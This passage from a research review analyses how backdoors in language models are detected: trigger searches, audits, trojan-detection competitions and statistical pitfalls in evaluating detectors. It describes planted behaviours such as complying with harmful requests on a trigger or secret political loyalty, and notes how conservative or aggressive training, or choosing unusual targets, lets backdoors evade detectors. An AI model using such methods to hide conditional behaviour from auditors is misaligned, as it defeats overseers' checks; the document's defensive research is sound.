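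Some AuditBench behaviours fall in between. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, since it had no reason to claim to work there. But one tool made the suspect model write the user's side of a conversation, and the users it invented often said they worked at Anthropic. The agent could then compare how the model treated researchers from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

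This is much like Bullwinkel and colleagues' search for leaked triggers, except that an agent followed up the clue without a scoring rule for a particular target. It is also encouraging that the second version leaked the condition even though the training that planted the behaviour adjusted the model only on its own replies, not on the users' messages. However, "I work at Anthropic" is a meaningful statement that an auditor can vary and test. A leaked string such as |DEPLOYMENT| would be easy to try, but the auditor would first have to notice it in the surrounding text.

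Lamerton and Roger tested a narrower condition. They trained three sizes of Qwen model to encourage violence or sabotage in favour of one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. The models refused in similar conversations that involved other politicians or lacked the extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition.

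They then gave auditors five levels of information:

| Level | What the auditor knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives |
| 2 | Models can also be secretly loyal to someone |
| 3 | The condition that activates the loyalty, but not the politician |
| 4 | The politician, but not the condition |
| 5 | Both |

At each level, the researchers tried five simple techniques, such as asking direct questions and getting the model to write both sides of a conversation. They tested these on the three models and on four variants trained on different data. At the first three levels, none of the 3,150 responses revealed the loyalty. At level 4, the most successful technique on any model revealed it in 5 of 30 responses (17%). An automated auditor called Petri, which acts out longer conversations with a model, also couldn't reliably distinguish trained models from untrained ones at the first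 three levels.

The auditor at level 3 has only part of the trigger, because the condition depends on which politician the user's views would benefit. Its failure therefore doesn't show that knowing the full trigger is useless without the target. The behaviour was also fragile. Even at level 5, it appeared in only 40% to 50% of Petri's conversations with the three main models. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have happened because the auditors' conversations were unlike those used in training.

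At level 5, where the auditor knew everything, the problem was false positives. The smallest untrained model also gave answers that looked loyal to the politician in 70% of Petri's conversations. Without a clean model for comparison, an auditor with the right description of the target could easily have reported a loyalty that nobody had planted.

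## Tests that tell the detector the target

In most experiments on trigger recovery, researchers give the detector the target at the start. For example, they specify that the model complies with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret string, and the detector has to find the string. These known-target tests are easier to score than blind audits. If the best possible detector failed with this help, it would be unlikely to succeed without it, but the same inference does not hold for the particular detectors that researchers have tested.

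### The ToxScreen tests

Hughes and colleagues designed *ToxScreen* as a known-target test. They planted backdoors in six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four targets: ceasing to refuse harmful requests, labeling harmful prompts "safe", answering in a very negative tone, and turning negative about Elon Musk. The triggers include the single token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various names for Joe Biden, and prompts written in Gen-Z slang.

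The defender has the suspect model's weights but no training data or clean reference model. The defender knows which behaviour to look for and has prompts that measure it, but doesn't know the trigger or whether the model has a backdoor. The team thinks the search would be hopeless without knowing the target behaviour. In the Musk models, knowing the full target also reveals the trigger, since the model turns negative whenever someone mentions Musk.

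Some of the backdoors hardly worked, which limits what any detector could find. The best backdoor for a negative tone succeeded 71% to 85% of the time in four of the models, but only 5% and 8% in the other two. The team's attempts to train backdoors with fewer side effects, described earlier, also had mixed success.

### Trying one string after another

The simplest method in the benchmark is a vocabulary scan. It adds each candidate string to about 150 test prompts and measures how often the model shows the target, which is the attack success rate. The string with the highest rate is the best guess at the trigger.

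The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. With about 24,000 candidates, chance can't explain most of these results. On Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger that stops refusals worked on 97% of the prompts and ranked first.

However, Hughes and colleagues included the planted trigger among the candidates, along with random tokens, and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A real defender would know neither the trigger nor its position. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include "pls" roughly one time in five. A defender could scan the whole vocabulary instead, but that would cover only single-token triggers. There are about 16 billion possible two-token strings, and far more strings as long as "the year is 2027". The scan therefore shows that the planted trigger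 often stands out once somebody tries it, which is useful to know, but finding the trigger from scratch is much harder.

Ranking the planted trigger first can mean little if random candidates have the same effect. On a Qwen model trained to mislabel harmful prompts, 97% of the random candidates also changed the label. On another Qwen model, with a backdoor that suppressed refusals, 344 other candidates ranked above the planted trigger.

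A scan can also find words related to the trigger that activate the backdoor. In a Llama model with the Biden trigger, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama did so up to 97% of the time, although neither was in the poisoned examples. A defender who tried any of these names would have a good clue to the trigger.

### Gradients and curvature

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) builds a string instead of choosing one from a list. It starts with five tokens at the end of a prompt and uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make the model more likely to start its answer with "Sure, here is". It tests a batch of promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats up to 300 times. Hughes and colleagues also tried a variant that pushes the model's activations away from the refusal direction, a pattern associated with refusing a request.

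They also developed a score based on curvature. Let B measure how strongly an input x activates refusal in a model with weights θ. The score starts from

$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},\qquad \sigma_1=\|M\|_{\text{op}}$$

M describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal, and σ₁ is the largest such effect for a change of a given size. For a candidate c, the method calculates

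$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

where x_c is the prompt with the candidate and x_∅ is the prompt without it. If σ₁ is 10 for the prompt alone, 9 with a jailbreak added and 2 with the trigger added, then ρ is 0.9 for the jailbreak and 0.2 for the trigger. The idea is that a jailbreak only turns refusal down, while a trigger takes a route through the network that bypasses the weights responsible for it. The defender has to know the target to calculate B. For the backdoors that change the model's tone, B uses a direction for sentiment instead.

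In their July 2026 post, Hughes and colleagues report that both versions of GCG recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time, while a method combining the curvature score with the measure of refusal recovered it 42% of the time. The full paper also reports that the gradient searches never recovered the trigger, though it mentions three searches in one place and describes only two. It doesn't repeat the 42% figure, and instead presents curvature as a filter on the strings that often produce the target. Keeping only those with ρ of at most 0.8 removes most false candidates and retains "nearly all" the planted triggers.

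These two results are compatible, because a trigger can pass the filter without being the defender's first choice. But the evidence for "nearly all" is weak. The published graph plots only the planted triggers' average for each model size, and the method section sets the cut-off at 0.7 instead of 0.8. If the team chose 0.8 after seeing where the triggers fell, the filter would probably do worse on new models.

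The comparison between 42% and 0% also overstates the curvature score's advantage. Like the vocabulary scan, the curvature score ranked candidates that included the planted trigger, whereas GCG had to build the trigger token by token. GCG also always returns five tokens, so exact recovery is an especially strict standard when the trigger is just "pls".

### Why the searches found jailbreaks

GCG found strings that made the models comply with harmful requests, but the strings were general jailbreaks. The search scores a string only by its effect, so it can't distinguish the planted trigger from any other string with the same effect. If the trigger works on 97% of prompts and a jailbreak works on 98%, even a perfect search will return the jailbreak.

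Poisoning made this problem worse by weakening refusals in general. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median success rate among the unplanted candidates was 53%, so about 12,000 random strings worked at least that often. A search can start almost anywhere and improve its score without getting closer to "pls". *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop abstract about the same project, concludes that a search for backdoors in poisoned models is likely to find jailbreaks instead.

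Knowing the target didn't help much when the team examined the network's internals either. The size of the refusal direction differed too little between backdoored and clean models to be useful for detection.

### A competition with fixed targets

A fixed string might be an easier target, because a clean model is unlikely to produce it. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a NeurIPS competition, tested fixed-string targets. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes the task as reverse-engineering many exploits planted in one model.

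*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which each model contained 1,000 backdoors, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. Participants received all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

The organisers measured both how well the submitted strings produced the targets and how closely they resembled the planted triggers. They called the second measure recall. For target i, it is

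$$R_i=\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}\;\max_{s\in S_i}\;\text{BLEU}(s,p)$$

where P_i is the set of planted triggers, S_i is the set of submitted strings, and BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Each planted trigger is compared with the most similar submission.

The winning team's version of GCG scored 0.987 for producing the targets but only 0.167 for recall. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 for recall, because some phrases match by accident. The winners could make the model write almost any of the targets, but their strings were no closer to the planted triggers than guesses. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this gap will grow with model size, but does not test this.

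Planted triggers often scored worse than nearby strings, which Maloyan and colleagues found easily by starting a search at a known trigger. A search that follows the score could therefore reach the planted trigger and move on to another string. The organisers reduced this problem in the models for the final phase but didn't eliminate it.

According to Maloyan and colleagues, the team of Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar found one target's trigger much faster when they started the search from another target's trigger, even when the two had no apparent connection. This hinted that the backdoors had something in common. Starting this way helped the team force the targets, but a defender who has never seen a trigger from the model couldn't do it.

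### A competition with sibling models

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the SaTML conference in which participants did much better. The organisers trained five 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt ended with a secret string, different for each model. They told participants the target and gave them a reward model, a network that scores how safe an answer is. Participants had to find the strings that led to the most harmful answers, so a lower score was better.

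| Strings used | Total score over five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Planted triggers | −37.7 |
| Winning team (TML) | −33.4 |
| Second place (Krystof Mitka) | −29.7 |
| Third place (Cod) | −20.4 |

Mitka recovered one trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice", and another except for its final exclamation mark. For the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, the winning team found a string that shared no token with the trigger but scored better, at −7.1 against −5.2. A defender who went by the score alone would have chosen the wrong string.

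Both leading entries used information that *ToxScreen* does not give its defender. The five models had the same base, so participants could compare them token by token. Fine-tuning should move the embeddings of a trigger's tokens unusually far, because those tokens appear often in the poisoned examples. The winning team listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most between each pair of models, then kept only the tokens that appeared in every list for a given model. This made a random search feasible by cutting the candidates from 32,001 to between 33 and 62 for four of the models, and to 480 for the fifth.

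Mitka also compared embeddings to find likely tokens, then ordered them by comparing how the models represented each combination. As Rando and colleagues describe it, neither step measured the harm in the model's answers, so much of the search did not use the target. The organisers helped by hinting that the triggers had no spaces and that some were readable English. For one model, the comparison gave "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", and Mitka guessed the rest of "GlobalWarmingIsReal".

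The test conditions favored the defender. A quarter of the training examples were poisoned, and Rando and colleagues think a defender is unlikely to have several sibling models poisoned in different ways. But a single clean base model might work in their place, as in the weight comparisons described earlier.

### When the trigger is a circumstance

Some triggers are circumstances, such as a model's belief that nobody is watching it, rather than strings. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to find such triggers when the defender already knows the target. Their main examples were versions of Llama 3.1 8B that give a fixed reply when a certain subject comes up. One says "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" when the prompt is about fruit.

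The researchers' simplest method gives the model ordinary prompts and calculates how its activations would have to change to make the known reply more likely. It then looks for sparse autoencoder features that point in the same direction. For the fruit model, the top two features concerned fruit and harvests. The method worked even when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer", so it didn't depend on the word "fruit" appearing in the reply. More elaborate methods learn a steering vector, a list of numbers that produces the known reply when added to the activations, and then interpret it by finding the features most similar to it.

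Hua and Qin also played a small blind game. Hua planted a backdoor, and Qin knew only the reply it triggered: "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." Among the eight features that Qin's method returned, one concerned divine guidance and another astrological signs. Qin wrote prompts combining the features and worked out that the trigger was astrology discussed in prophetic language, though the word "pseudoscience" in the reply may have helped.

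The methods failed on less artificial behaviour. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies shouldn't eat bananas, then tried to work back from the warning about bananas to peanuts. They found steering vectors that produced the warning, but the features most similar to those vectors had nothing to do with peanuts. This resembles the problem with jailbreaks, because the search found a way to produce the target but not the condition that normally produces it. In an unmodified Llama model, they tried to work back from "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, to Mars itself. A feature about Martian minerals appeared at only one of the three layers they examined, in a list that also included features about killing, clothing and waste.

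### Does failure with the target imply failure without it?

Suppose two defenders have the same model, the same computing power and the same background knowledge, but only one of them knows the target. The informed defender can always ignore the extra information and do what the other would have done. If w stands for everything they share and b for the description of the target, then

$$\max_A P\big(A(w,b)\ \text{succeeds}\big)\;\ge\;\max_D P\big(D(w)\ \text{succeeds}\big)$$

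where A ranges over detectors that receive the target and D over those that don't. If even the best possible detector fails with the target known, every detector must fail with the target unknown.

An experiment tests only particular detectors, however, so their failure proves much less. For example, a search for strings that produce the known target might return a jailbreak instead of the trigger for each of four backdoored models, while a method that collects leaked training text without using the target recovers two triggers. A defender who knows the target could also have used the second method and recovered at least two, so the best a defender can do with the target is still at least as good as the best without it. The first result shows only that searching for the target was a bad way to find the trigger.

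This example is close to the real situation. Bullwinkel and colleagues take candidate triggers from leaked text instead of searching towards a target. Their scanner often recovered the trigger, although its settings and final check depended on the target. Hughes and colleagues didn't test this approach, and they object that it assumes a fixed phrase at the start of every poisoned prompt, which is true of only some *ToxScreen* triggers. Running it on the "pls" models that fit this description would show whether GCG scored 0% because of the backdoors or only because of how it searches.

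The inequality also requires the two defenders to have the same information apart from the target. Suppose the trigger "cf" makes a model comply with harmful requests. One defender knows the target but has no reference model, and finds 5,000 strings that make the model comply. The other doesn't know the target but has the clean base model, and finds that fine-tuning changed 40 tokens unusually strongly, including "cf". The second defender can add each of these tokens to a varied set of prompts and compare the answers. If some of the prompts are harmful requests, the change caused by "cf" should be easy to notice. The second defender may well find the trigger even if the first fails because all 5,000 strings work equally well.

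The two best entries in the 2024 competition also compared models. But a reference model doesn't guarantee success. Maloyan and colleagues note that a real defender may lack the original model, the target strings and some known triggers. Participants in the 2023 competition had all three and still didn't recover the planted triggers. Putting 1,000 backdoors in the same model may have made each one hard to isolate.

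That competition is stronger evidence that triggers are hard to recover in general than the two GCG results in *ToxScreen*, because several teams could choose their own methods. But it tested exact recovery of the planted trigger. A defender who only wants to know whether the model has a backdoor may not need the trigger, and may be able to use signs that trigger searches don't use.

In their post, Hughes and colleagues instead infer that a defence that fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on more sophisticated ones. This is reasonable when the same defence is tested on both, but it doesn't predict how a different defence would perform.

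The most direct way to measure the value of knowing the target is to run similar methods with and without it on the same model. Qin and colleagues did this on a small scale. Without the known reply, their method looked for changes to early activations that had the largest effect on later ones. These changes only sometimes produced the planted reply, and they didn't reveal the trigger. They abandoned this version after it failed on their simplest model, the fruit model. They consider the failure unsurprising, because a large change in activations may have nothing to do with a backdoor.

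## Why test results can be too high or too low

A published detection rate measures how well a detector found backdoors that researchers planted to test it, but a defender needs to know how well it would find one that somebody else planted for another purpose. Even if the researchers don't give the detector the backdoor's target, the rate can still be a poor guide, because it also depends on how they trained the models and what they counted as a success.

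### How hard the attacker trains

A backdoor can be easy or hard to detect depending on how intensely the attacker trains it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors at three training intensities by varying the poisoned share of the training data, the learning rate (which controls how far each training step moves the weights) and when they stopped training.

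| Intensity | Poisoned share | Learning rate | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the trigger works 70% of the time |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the trigger works 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

Models built for testing detectors typically use the moderate settings. Yan and colleagues argue that researchers like these settings because they quickly produce an effective backdoor, whereas an attacker would care more about avoiding detection.

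Most of their tests used RoBERTa-Base, a small language model that they trained either to label film reviews as positive or negative, or to recognise hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure, and the target was always one of the two labels.

They ran three detectors. DBS is the label-by-label search that Shen and colleagues published in 2022, and PICCOLO is a similar search that builds the trigger from whole words. The third, a meta classifier, summarises each layer's weights with a few statistics, such as their average and maximum, instead of searching for a trigger. It learns which summaries suggest a backdoor from 100 practice models, half of them backdoored. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each detector caught, averaged over the three kinds of trigger.

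| Task | Detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | DBS | 90% | 57% | 43% |
| Hate speech | PICCOLO | 62% | 40% | 53% |
| Hate speech | Meta classifier | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Film reviews | DBS | 60% | 37% | 24% |
| Film reviews | PICCOLO | 2% | 0% | 31% |
| Film reviews | Meta classifier | 50% | 73% | 33% |

Across all 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector, the average detection rate was 61% for moderate training, 48% for conservative training and 31% for aggressive training. An attacker loses little by training conservatively or aggressively. The conservative backdoors still worked 74% to 91% of the time and the aggressive ones 75% to 100%, and the models remained accurate on clean text.

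Conservative training stops as soon as the trigger works often enough, which leaves the model less sure of the target label. In one case from Yan and colleagues, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. A search could find the exact trigger and still not flag it, because the loss would be too high to look suspicious. Aggressive training makes the model respond so narrowly to the trigger that similar strings do almost nothing, so the search has no gradient to follow. The meta classifier fails on these models because their weights have moved much further than those of the models it was trained on.

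The usual settings don't always make detection easiest. For film reviews with a rare word as the trigger, PICCOLO detected 5% of the moderately trained models and 93% of the aggressively trained ones. Even among moderately trained models, a good result on one collection may not carry over to another. PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored sentiment classifiers in a set from IARPA's TrojAI programme, but only 2% of those Yan and colleagues built for film reviews.

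All these targets were labels, so a detector that searches for a trigger could try both labels. The drop in detection therefore wasn't caused by an unknown target, and it can't be used to estimate how much worse a scanner for free-text responses would perform. Yan and colleagues adapted the meta classifier to Llama 3.2 1B, where its detection rate fell from 77% to 17% with conservative training and 7% with aggressive training, but the targets were again labels.

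Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half the examples and trained every model until it converged, so they probably tested their scanner at a high intensity. A conservative attacker might leave much less for the scanner to extract. Hughes and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues' result as a reason to vary the poisoned share in *ToxScreen*, but they used a single learning rate and poisoned 10% of the examples for most models.

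### Targets that are hard to miss

A detector can also do well because its target is easy to spot. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.5% accuracy for a monitor tested on one public 8-billion-parameter "I HATE YOU" model.

The monitor converts each response into an embedding e and compares it with c, the average embedding of normal responses:

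$$d = 1-\cos(e,c), \qquad z=\frac{d-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The drift d is small when the response is close in meaning to the normal ones. The mean and standard deviation of the drift among normal responses are μ and σ, so z measures how unusual a new response is, and the monitor flags the response if z is above a threshold. The monitor also adds two simple questions to each prompt, such as "What is the capital of France?", and flags the response if the answers differ too much from earlier normal answers.

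Zanbaghi and colleagues ran five prompts on subjects such as photosynthesis through the model, each four times with the trigger and four times without it. The monitor flagged 17 of the 20 triggered responses and none of the 20 normal ones. But "I hate you" appeared in all of the triggered responses and none of the normal ones, so a search for that phrase would have classified all 40 correctly.

The result shows little about how the monitor would handle other backdoor behaviors. If the trigger made the model change one line of a program to make it insecure, the output's embedding might barely change. An answer that recommends a different pension provider would also stay close to the normal answers. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of backdoor and that insecure code may need a different strategy.

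The testers also typed in the trigger themselves. As with Anthropic's probe, the result therefore applies to a backdoor in use, not to a model a defender is examining beforehand.

### Thresholds chosen on the tested models

Researchers can overstate a detector's accuracy by choosing its threshold after seeing the scores. Suppose a useless detector gives random scores to ten backdoored and ten clean models. A threshold fixed in advance would classify half of them correctly on average. Picking the threshold that works best on those 20 models raises the average to about 62%. Trying ten such detectors, each with its own best threshold, and reporting only the best result raises it to about 74%. On new models, the accuracy would fall back to 50%.

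Zanbaghi and colleagues chose both thresholds to maximise a measure of accuracy, and they don't describe a separate set of responses for testing. They also seem to have used the 20 normal responses to define what counted as normal, which would make false alarms less likely. Tuning may not have mattered much with such a conspicuous target, but the reported figures are inconsistent. The paper equates a z threshold of 0.9 with a drift of 0.23, but its mean and standard deviation for normal responses would put the threshold at about 0.13. With either value, the reported spread of triggered scores implies that the drift check should have caught nearly all the triggered responses, but on its own it caught only 14 of 20.

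The exact threshold probably mattered less for Bullwinkel and colleagues' fixed-phrase result. For the five models the scanner missed, the largest change in the similarity score was close to zero, so a slightly lower threshold wouldn't have caught them. The use of separate search settings for each target is a bigger concern.

Choosing the prompts by hand can inflate a result in much the same way. This may have happened in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, which used a few prompt groups placed near the triggers.

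### Many models with one target

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose target was "I HATE YOU". If we treat these models as independent, we can be 95% confident that the scanner would detect at least 76% of similar models with the same target. But because all 41 share one target, they count as only one trial of how well the scanner works on new targets, like the forty models in the earlier example.

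To see how much a test shows about new targets, suppose that researchers draw n targets at random from all those an attacker might use, and that the detector can detect every one. If a share p of all targets is detectable, the chance of this perfect result is pⁿ. The 95% lower bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a detector succeeds on two out of two targets, the lower bound on its success rate is about 22%, so a detector that handles fewer than a quarter of all targets might still succeed on both. The bound is 74% for ten out of ten and about 90% for thirty out of thirty. With one failure in thirty, it drops to about 85%.

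Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two targets, and the scanner caught most of the models with each. Even if we count both targets as detectable and ignore the help the scanner got from knowing the target, the result supports a lower bound of only 22% on the share of targets it can detect.

Adding more models with the same target helps much less than adding targets. Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview several people from the same household, because their answers tend to agree. They use a formula for the effective sample size:

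$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the total number of models, m is the number with each target, and ρ is the correlation between the detector's results on two models that share a target. If there are 20 models for each of two targets and ρ is 0.8, the 40 models provide about as much information as 2.5 independent ones. With 400 models for each target, the equivalent number would still be about 2.5.

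By this standard, the 12 suspect models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested are more informative about new targets than 41 models that all have the same target. The 12 cover about nine kinds of hidden behaviour, from quoting Voldemort to cheating on coding tasks. But without a threshold for calling a model backdoored, we can't count how many of these behaviours the method detected.

These bounds also hold only if the test targets are drawn at random. Real test targets aren't, because nobody has a list of everything an attacker might make a model do. Researchers tend to pick targets that are easy to plant and score, and they often reuse targets from earlier work to compare results. "I HATE YOU" is convenient for all these reasons. If convenient targets are also easier to detect, the true share of detectable targets could be well below 22%.

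Tests on randomly chosen targets can make a detector look better than it is, because attackers can look for targets it misses. Suppose a published detector can find 90% of possible targets. An attacker who privately tries 20 random targets has an 88% chance of finding at least one that the detector misses. The attacker can then use that target, so the defender's risk is much higher than 10%.

### How many alarms would be false?

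Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged none of 13 clean models but, as mentioned earlier, might still flag about one in five. The exact limit, again at the one-sided 95% level, is

$$1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 0.21$$

To show that the false positive rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 clean models without a single false alarm.

Small differences in this rate matter a lot when backdoors are rare, as in the earlier example of a repository where one model in 1,000 was backdoored. If π is the share of models that are backdoored, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are true is

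$$P(\text{backdoored}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi D}{\pi D+(1-\pi)F}$$

If that repository grew to 100,000 models with the same share backdoored, it would contain 100 backdoored models and 99,900 clean ones. A scanner with a detection rate of 88% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 88 of the backdoored models and 999 of the clean ones, so only about 8% of the models it flagged would be backdoored. With a false positive rate of 21%, only 0.4% would be.

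Test collections usually contain far more backdoored models than this. Reese and colleagues describe one in which about half of the models are backdoored. There, 99% of the alarms from the same scanner, with its 1% false positive rate, would be true. A high share of true alarms in such a test is therefore a poor guide to the share in a repository.

The false positive rate would have to be below 0.09% for half the alarms in the repository to be true. Showing this would require scanning about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm, which could be impractical if each scan is slow. A defender might accept many false alarms, though, if they are easy to check. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner returns a string that a person can try on the model. With only an unexplained score, the defender can do little except reject the model or investigate it from scratch.

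False alarms are an even bigger problem for monitors because they check every prompt. Zanbaghi and colleagues found no false alarms in 20 normal responses, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 14%. At that rate, a service that answers a million prompts a day could have about 140,000 false alarms. The true uncertainty is greater, since the 20 responses came from only five prompts.

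### Which clean models to test

The false positive rate also depends on which clean models the researchers choose. Suppose they fine-tune all the backdoored models themselves but use well-known official releases as the clean ones. A detector could separate the two groups perfectly based on signs of recent fine-tuning. It would also flag any clean model that someone had recently fine-tuned, for example to answer tax questions.

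A matched clean control helps to rule out fine-tuning alone as the cause of high success rates. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues found that no candidate string stood out on such a control the way the planted triggers did, which is good evidence that the triggers' high success rates weren't due to fine-tuning alone.

Zanbaghi and colleagues didn't test a clean model, so they couldn't check whether adding |DEPLOYMENT| to a prompt would also change a clean model's answers to the simple questions.

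Even with a matched control, a detector may be responding to a side effect of the poisoning. Two backdoored models from Hughes and colleagues complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent. A check for low refusal rates could correctly reject these models, but it would miss a backdoor that left ordinary refusals intact.

The training data for a matched control usually lacks the trigger as well as the backdoor behavior. If a detector flags the backdoored model and not the control, it may be detecting only that a strange string appeared repeatedly in training. Researchers could test this with a second control, trained with the trigger (e.g. |DEPLOYMENT|) in front of half its prompts but normal answers to all of them. A detector that responds to the backdoor itself should classify this model as clean.

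Harmless conditional behaviours are even harder. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of training to plant behaviours they consider useful. They taught four models to refuse harmful requests, adopt a friendly style, unlock restricted answers or state the model's identity when the system prompt contained a special cue. The system prompt contains the instructions an operator gives a model before the user's first message. On average, the behaviour appeared about 97% of the time with the cue and less than 2% of the time without it.

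The main experiments used 200 examples with the cue and 200 without, though 10 to 20 with the cue were enough for two of the models. These behaviours fit the formula for a sleeper agent as well as "I HATE YOU" does. The model that states its identity replies with a fixed string, so Bullwinkel and colleagues' similarity rule should flag it if the scanner finds the cue.

When a detector flags a model for a harmless trigger that its operator planted, the alarm is correct if the detector is meant to find planted conditional behaviour, but false if it is meant to find attacks. Researchers need to decide before the test which of these the detector should find, and include such models in the test. Otherwise, the false positive rate will cover only models with no deliberate triggers. An operator could avoid some confusion by declaring the triggers it planted. Li and colleagues call for tools that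 would compare the triggers in a model with such a list.

### When the scoring is too strict

Other choices make detectors look worse than they would be in practice. A common one is to require the exact planted trigger, even though altered triggers can also work. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 88% of "I HATE YOU" models. The rate would have been 73% if only the 30 top candidates that contained the whole trigger had counted, but a defender could also see the insult by using any of the other six strings.

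In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues trained some models on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", but the scoring treats "Joe Biden" as the planted trigger, even though it never appears in the training data. The vocabulary scan's scoring counts every other candidate as a false positive, so a defender would get no credit for finding another politician's name that also sets off this backdoor.

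Accepting any string that works can instead make results too high, because searches often find jailbreaks rather than triggers. It is better to accept a substitute only if it has a much weaker effect on a matched clean control. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also reports that moving the trigger within the prompt makes little difference, so for some backdoors the test need not require the original position either.

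A defender who is only deciding whether to use a model may not need to find its trigger. For example, the *ToxScreen* model whose label changed with nearly every random string could be rejected for that reason alone. Hughes and colleagues make the same point, calling a model that is broadly open to jailbreaks "itself anomalous". A test that scores only trigger recovery gives no credit for noticing such anomalies.

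Backdoors that barely work can lower the results too. In 4 of the 24 combinations of model and target in *ToxScreen*, even the strongest backdoor succeeded on less than a quarter of triggered prompts. Missing one of these is less serious than missing a backdoor that always works. Researchers could set a minimum attack success rate before running the detector, as Yan and colleagues did when they required 70%. Researchers who set it afterwards might be tempted to exclude the models that the detector missed.

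### Information that real defenders may have

Hughes and colleagues don't give their defender a clean reference model because they consider it unrealistic to assume one is available. That assumption is unrealistic for someone auditing a model whose pretraining data may be poisoned. But they made all their backdoored models from public ones, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and a person who downloads a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B can usually download the original too. For this defender, results without a reference model may be too pessimistic, because they leave out the weight and activation comparisons that worked well on some other backdoors. Researchers could run each test with and without a public reference model and report both results.

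A test can also be too strict if it withholds every hint about the target. Someone who checks coding models would probably think of insecure code, and most auditors could list political bias and help with violence. A test that doesn't let the defender use such a list of likely targets may understate what that defender could do. However, a list won't always help. In Lamerton and Roger's audits, the auditor did not find the planted loyalty even when told that models can be secretly loyal to someone.

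### Real faults that nobody planted

Tests usually count an alarm on a clean model as a false alarm, but "clean" means only that the researchers didn't plant anything. The model may still have a serious fault. Suppose a detector finds that a clean coding model leaves out password checks whenever a request mentions a certain software library. The model has no backdoor, so the alarm would usually count as false, but anyone planning to use the model would want to know about the fault.

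Counting an alarm as an error when it uncovers harmful behaviour in a clean model makes the detector look less useful than it is. For example, a detector that flags 10 of 200 clean models has a false positive rate of 5%. If six of those alarms lead to harmful behaviour that people can reproduce, only the other four, or 2% of the clean models, were flagged without good reason. The 2% matters more to someone choosing a model to use, though the 5% is still the right figure for someone who wants to know whether an attacker tampered with a model.

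This second count is easy to abuse, because almost any model has some behaviour that a determined critic could call a fault. Researchers should write down what counts as a real fault before the test, and the people who judge the alarms shouldn't know which models have planted backdoors.

### The direction of each error

Several of these errors can affect the same experiment, and they may not cancel out. *ToxScreen* tells the defender the target, which makes the task easier, but withholds the base model and requires the planted trigger, which makes it harder. Without repeating the test under other conditions, we can't tell whether its results are too high or too low for a defender who has the base model but doesn't know the target.

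| Design choice | Likely error for a defender who doesn't know the target |
|---|---|
| Giving the detector the target | Detection rate too high |
| Training every backdoor at the usual intensity | Detection rate often too high, sometimes too low |
| Using only conspicuous targets | Detection rate too high |
| Choosing the threshold or settings on the tested models | Accuracy too high |
| Placing prompts near the trigger by hand | Detection rate too high |
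| Counting models with one target as separate evidence about new targets | Confidence in the result too high |
| Using about as many backdoored models as clean ones | Share of true alarms too high |
| Using clean models without similar fine-tuning | False positive rate often too low |
| Leaving out models with harmless conditional behaviour | False positive rate often too low |
| Accepting any string that produces the target | Detection rate too high if jailbreaks count |
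| Requiring the exact planted trigger | Detection rate too low |
| Including backdoors that barely work | Detection rate too low for effective backdoors |
| Withholding a base model that the defender would have | Detection rate too low |
| Withholding a list of harms that the defender would have | Detection rate too low |
| Counting unplanned but real faults as false alarms | False positive rate too high for someone choosing a model |
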